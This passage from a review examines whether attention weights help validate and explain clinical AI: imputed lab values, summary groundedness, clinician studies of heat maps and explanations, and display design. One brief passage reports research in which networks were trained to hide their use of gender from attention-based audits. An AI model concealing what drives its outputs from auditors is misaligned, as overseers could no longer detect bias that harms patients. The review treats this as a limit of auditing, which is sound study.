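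The guarantee requires the calibration visits and the new visits to be exchangeable, or statistically interchangeable. The team hid known HbA1c results at random, so this assumption is reasonable in their tests. It is much less certain for visits at which a doctor decided not to order the test, and it could fail at another hospital or after a change in testing rules. The proof also requires that no two scores are equal. Even if all these conditions hold, the guarantee covers the released estimates as a whole, so the share of bad estimates could be much higher for one group of patients.

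One of the team's experiments raises doubts about whether the conditions held. In theory, a worse risk score should lead the software to release fewer estimates, without raising the false discovery rate above the target. But when the team removed the penalty for visits with few links, the share of bad estimates rose to 36% on the Mayo Clinic data and 63% on MIMIC-III, above the targets of 15% and 35%. Tied scores may be part of the reason. A visit with no links gets the same estimate in every run, so without the penalty its risk score is exactly zero, which marks the estimate as perfectly safe. The result could also be due to the software releasing very few estimates.

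The team chose the targets after looking at how many estimates each would release and how many of those were bad, because stricter targets sometimes left almost nothing to release. A hospital would have to set its target in advance for the guarantee to apply. The team has not yet tested whether the released values improve risk predictions or treatment decisions.

Researchers could also run conformal selection with an attention weight in place of the risk score, treating a low weight as a high risk. If the conditions held, the false discovery rate would stay below the target even if the weights were uninformative, but the software would then release few estimates or none. Researchers could therefore use the number of estimates released to measure how useful the weights are as a guide to reliability.

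### An attention signal checked against labelled errors

*From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests an attention signal against known errors in another clinical task, summarising radiology reports and conversations between doctors and patients. The language models that write these summaries sometimes include statements that the source doesn't support. These errors are in the model's output rather than in imputed inputs, but the same method of validation could also work for imputation.

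For each token of the summary, Yan and colleagues average the attention weights over all layers and heads, add up the weights on each source sentence, and take the largest total. A summary sentence's groundedness score is the average of these largest totals over its tokens, so it is high if the attention concentrated on particular source sentences. For example, a four-token sentence with largest totals of 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 has a score of 0.02.

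Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, labelled each summary sentence as supported, partly supported or unsupported. Yan and colleagues counted partly supported and unsupported sentences as errors, which made up about 38% of each model's sentences. They then tested how well the groundedness score separates correct sentences from errors and compared it with a simple baseline, the similarity in meaning between the summary sentence and the closest source sentence.

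| | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (medical) | Qwen3-8B (general) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of groundedness | 0.767 | 0.586 |
| AUROC of similarity | 0.764 | 0.697 |
| Errors among the 20 lowest groundedness scores | 20 | 15 |

In the medical model, the attention score is about as good as the rival method and doesn't require an additional model. Withholding the 20% of sentences with the lowest scores raised the share of supported sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. In the general model, the score is somewhat better than chance but clearly worse than the rival method, and withholding sentences raised the share from 62.2% to at most about 65%.

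Even the general model's AUROC of 0.586 is favourable, because Yan and colleagues tried six ways of combining the token totals and reported the best one for each model, chosen on the same data used to score it. The general model scored best with the maximum, while the average gave only 0.518.

Yan and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to medical training, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The labels are another weakness, since the team checked only 100 of them by hand. The study still gives a hospital a reason to trust this signal in one model and not the other, even though both models' scores come from the same formula.

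## How do clinicians read attention displays?

Even a signal a hospital has validated helps only if clinicians read it correctly. Most studies of attention displays have asked clinicians to rate the displays. Most experiments that measure clinicians' decisions have used other kinds of explanation, such as heat maps on X-rays, so they are only indirect evidence about attention weights.

### How clinicians rate attention weights

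Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five medical experts to classify 200 biomedical articles each by study design, such as systematic review or randomised trial. For each article, the experts saw the abstract, the label a Transformer had predicted, and the label's probability. The abstract either omitted the attention weights or showed each word's weight as background colour, text brightness or a bar under the word. The experts then rated how helpful the highlighted words and the probability had been, from 1 to 5.

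The highlighted words received low ratings. Their average rating for each type of article was between 1.57 and 1.75 when they were highlighted with bars, and between 2.03 and 2.58 with background colour or text brightness. The predicted probability received an average rating above 4 for every type of article.

The Transformer had an F1 score of 0.97, so poor model performance does not explain the low ratings. The ratings also changed with the visual form, even though the weights always came from the same layer of the same network, so they partly reflect how the weights were drawn. The experts found bars the least helpful and the most frustrating, although design theory favours bars because people read lengths more precisely than shades. Five experts are too few to settle which form is best, and Carvallo and colleagues do not report whether any form improved the experts' own sorting.

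Another group of clinicians gave higher ratings. Zhao, Hu and Fang (2026), in *Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification*, built a network that sorts rehabilitation patients with rare diseases into risk groups. Twelve rehabilitation specialists rated 100 of its attention maps from 1 to 5:

| Question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Consistency with medical knowledge | 4.01 |
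| Clinical relevance | 3.82 |
| Actionability | 3.54 |
| Potential to mislead | 2.31 |

The specialists noted that some maps emphasised unexpected features without a clear clinical reason. The low score for potential to mislead offers little reassurance, because such ratings measure how plausible a map looks rather than how faithfully it reflects the model's computation.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that unusual attention patterns might warn clinicians of unreliable predictions, but they did not test this. They tested a more direct signal, the entropy of the predicted probabilities over 50 runs with random dropout, which is higher when the network is less certain. The entropy averaged 0.71 for wrong predictions and 0.42 for correct ones.

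Clinicians' ratings of an explanation may not reflect how much they use it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive-care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin for sepsis. A screen showed a recommended dose and four explanations of it, including a list of the five most important inputs. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of individual explanations did not correlate with how often they looked at each one. Similarly, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes earlier research in which clinicians relied on AI advice despite expressing scepticism about it.

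### Do explanations help clinicians notice a wrong model?

The best-known experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), is a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They first worked without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from deliberately biased ones. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray regions the model had used most.

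| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered about 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study therefore can't rule out a modest benefit, but the heat maps did not solve the problem.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as bone density, instead of the lungs, so anyone who knew what to look for could see the bias. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

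*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point drop in accuracy while arguing that explanations can make it harder to detect errors. This experiment does not support that argument, because accuracy fell at least as much without heat maps.

Explanations also add little in some studies where the AI is mostly right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

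Physicians do catch some bad advice. In the experiment that supplied the eye-tracking data, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues gave 38 physicians safe and unsafe recommendations (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 2025). The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones. They said they would either stop or seek a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones.

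Nagendran and colleagues found that physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. The explanations don't seem to have been the reason, since almost all of the increase went to the recommendation itself. Average fixations on an explanation rose from 75 to 94, but the study was too small to confirm that difference.

The type of error may explain why these physicians did better than the clinicians in the X-ray study. The unsafe doses were extreme, so an experienced physician could recognise them without knowing how the AI chose them, whereas a mistakenly high pneumonia score for an 82-year-old looks reasonable. Errors in imputed values often look reasonable too, because imputation usually produces numbers that a patient could well have.

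A wrong explanation can also do harm. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 cases and compared their choices with an expert panel's.

| Help | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
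| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Adding the explanation did not significantly improve accuracy over the AI dose alone. The clinicians also saw the same cases at each step, so practice could account for part of the gain. In ten cases, the team secretly shuffled the explanations so that they made no medical sense. The shuffled explanations weakened or reversed the benefit, which the team measured by combining accuracy and confidence. Junior doctors were especially vulnerable to them.

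He and colleagues also had experts correct the explanations, which did not use attention weights. One of the experts' rules stopped the explanations from emphasising missing records. But the rules changed only the explanations, not the dosing model. If that model relies on a test being missing, the rule hides this from the doctor and makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful.

### Displays for clinicians and displays for developers

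In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanations can't reassure a doctor about an individual prediction. A heat map shows which region mattered but not which feature in it the model used, so the doctor has to guess, and may assume it was the feature a doctor would have used. The explanation can also be wrong. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on thorough validation of the model, and see explanations as more useful for developing and auditing models.

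Clinicians have a reason to want explanations, which can help them resolve disagreements with a model. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, describes one clinician who would look for an explanation when a risk score disagreed with their own judgement, but probably not when it agreed. However, a plausible explanation could persuade a doctor who was right to disagree, and errors on which the doctor and the model agree may go unchecked.

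Developers are better placed to use these displays than clinicians, who see one patient at a time and have to decide quickly. A developer can look at hundreds of heat maps, notice that they keep highlighting bones, and test whether the model's predictions follow age. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, likewise credits explanation methods with letting people detect implausible model behaviour.

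Auditors can also check the explanations themselves. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examines attention-based explanations from a system that rates surgeons' skills. For needle handling, the explanations had an AUPRC of about 0.54 when the patient's prostate was 49 ml or smaller and 0.47 when it was larger. A surgeon could not have discovered this difference from their own feedback alone.

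An audit based on attention can find a problem in a model, but it can't rule one out. Pruthi and colleagues trained networks to hide their use of gender, and those networks would have passed such an audit.

### A high weight on an imputed creatinine

Suppose a screen shows a 30% risk of death. Below it is a creatinine of 1.8 mg/dL with an attention weight of 0.45, the largest on the screen. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and 1.8 is high for most adults. The software imputed this value, but the screen does not show that. A clinician could interpret the weight in at least four ways:

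| Interpretation | Does the weight support it? | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The value is trustworthy | No | Compare estimates with hidden creatinine results |
| Creatinine matters for predicting death | Weakly | Compare models trained with and without creatinine |
| The value drove the score | It is a reason to check | Rerun the model with other creatinine values |
| The missing test drove the score | It is a reason to check | Rerun the model with the flag changed to "measured" |

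The weight shows only that one layer gave a large share of its attention to the creatinine entry, which contains both a number and a flag for whether staff ran the test. Two models could give this entry the same weight and the patient the same risk for different reasons. In model A, each doubling of creatinine adds 0.8 to the log-odds of death, and the flag has no effect. In model B, a doubling adds only 0.05, but a missing test lowers the log-odds by 0.7, because doctors tend to skip the test in healthier patients.

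| Creatinine entry | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8, missing (as on the screen) | 30% | 30% |
| 0.9, missing | 16% | 29% |
| 3.6, missing | 49% | 31% |
| 1.8, measured | 30% | 46% |

The number drove the score in model A, and the missing test drove it in model B. A more useful display would leave out the weight and show the following for model A:

| Line | Display |
|---|---|
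| Predicted risk of death | 30% |
| Creatinine | 1.8 mg/dL, **imputed** |
| Last measured | 26 hours ago, 1.2 mg/dL |
| 90% interval for the current value | 0.9 to 3.6 mg/dL |
| Risk across that interval | 16% to 49% |

Clinicians can use the interval to judge how far to trust the value, and the last line to see how much the uncertainty affects the score. Here, a blood test could change the score greatly. For model B, the last line would read "29% to 31%", so the exact creatinine level would hardly affect the score.

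Model B's display needs one more line showing the risk if the entry were marked as measured. Without it, a clinician might order the test, get a result of exactly 1.8, and see the risk jump from 30% to 46% although the patient had not changed. The clinician would have ordered this test only because of a question about the display, not out of worry about the patient.

The display depends on an accurate interval, so developers would have to check the interval against results withheld from the software or newly measured. They would also need to vary related imputed values together. If the software had also estimated urea, which tends to rise with creatinine in kidney failure, changing creatinine alone would create combinations that few patients have. Developers should also run the model on several values within the interval, because the highest predicted risk may not be at either end.

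If a display hides a doubtful estimate, clinicians may read meaning into the gap, much as networks can use missing values as a signal. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 clinicians on treatment decisions for respiratory failure. Inaccurate AI predictions lowered their accuracy from 62% to 50%. When the AI withheld those predictions and displayed a message that it "defers to you", accuracy partly recovered. But clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction did not mean the patient was healthy. The study hid predictions, not input values, but a blank creatinine value could have a similar effect.

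None of these studies tested a display like the one above, but clinicians seem to like seeing predictions. In the case study *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), developers expected to need methods such as SHAP and LIME, but found that a graph of predictions in five-second windows built trust best. Clinicians can still trust a prediction that is wrong. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* recommends measuring whether clinicians detect failures, how much they rely on the AI and when they override it. For the creatinine display, a trial could include some badly wrong estimates and count how often clinicians repeat the test.

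### What regulators ask for

In the United States, decision-support software for clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. According to the National Law Review, this involves showing relevant patient information and other "knowns" and "unknowns", and the CITI Program, a training provider, mentions missing or odd inputs. Marking a creatinine value as imputed would serve this purpose better than showing its attention weight. Many intensive-care models would count as devices anyway, since the FDA includes software that analyses continuous readings or predicts a cardiovascular event within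 24 hours. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and to allow human oversight that accounts for over-reliance. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* notes that medical technologies must still comply with both the AI Act and the EU's device regulations.
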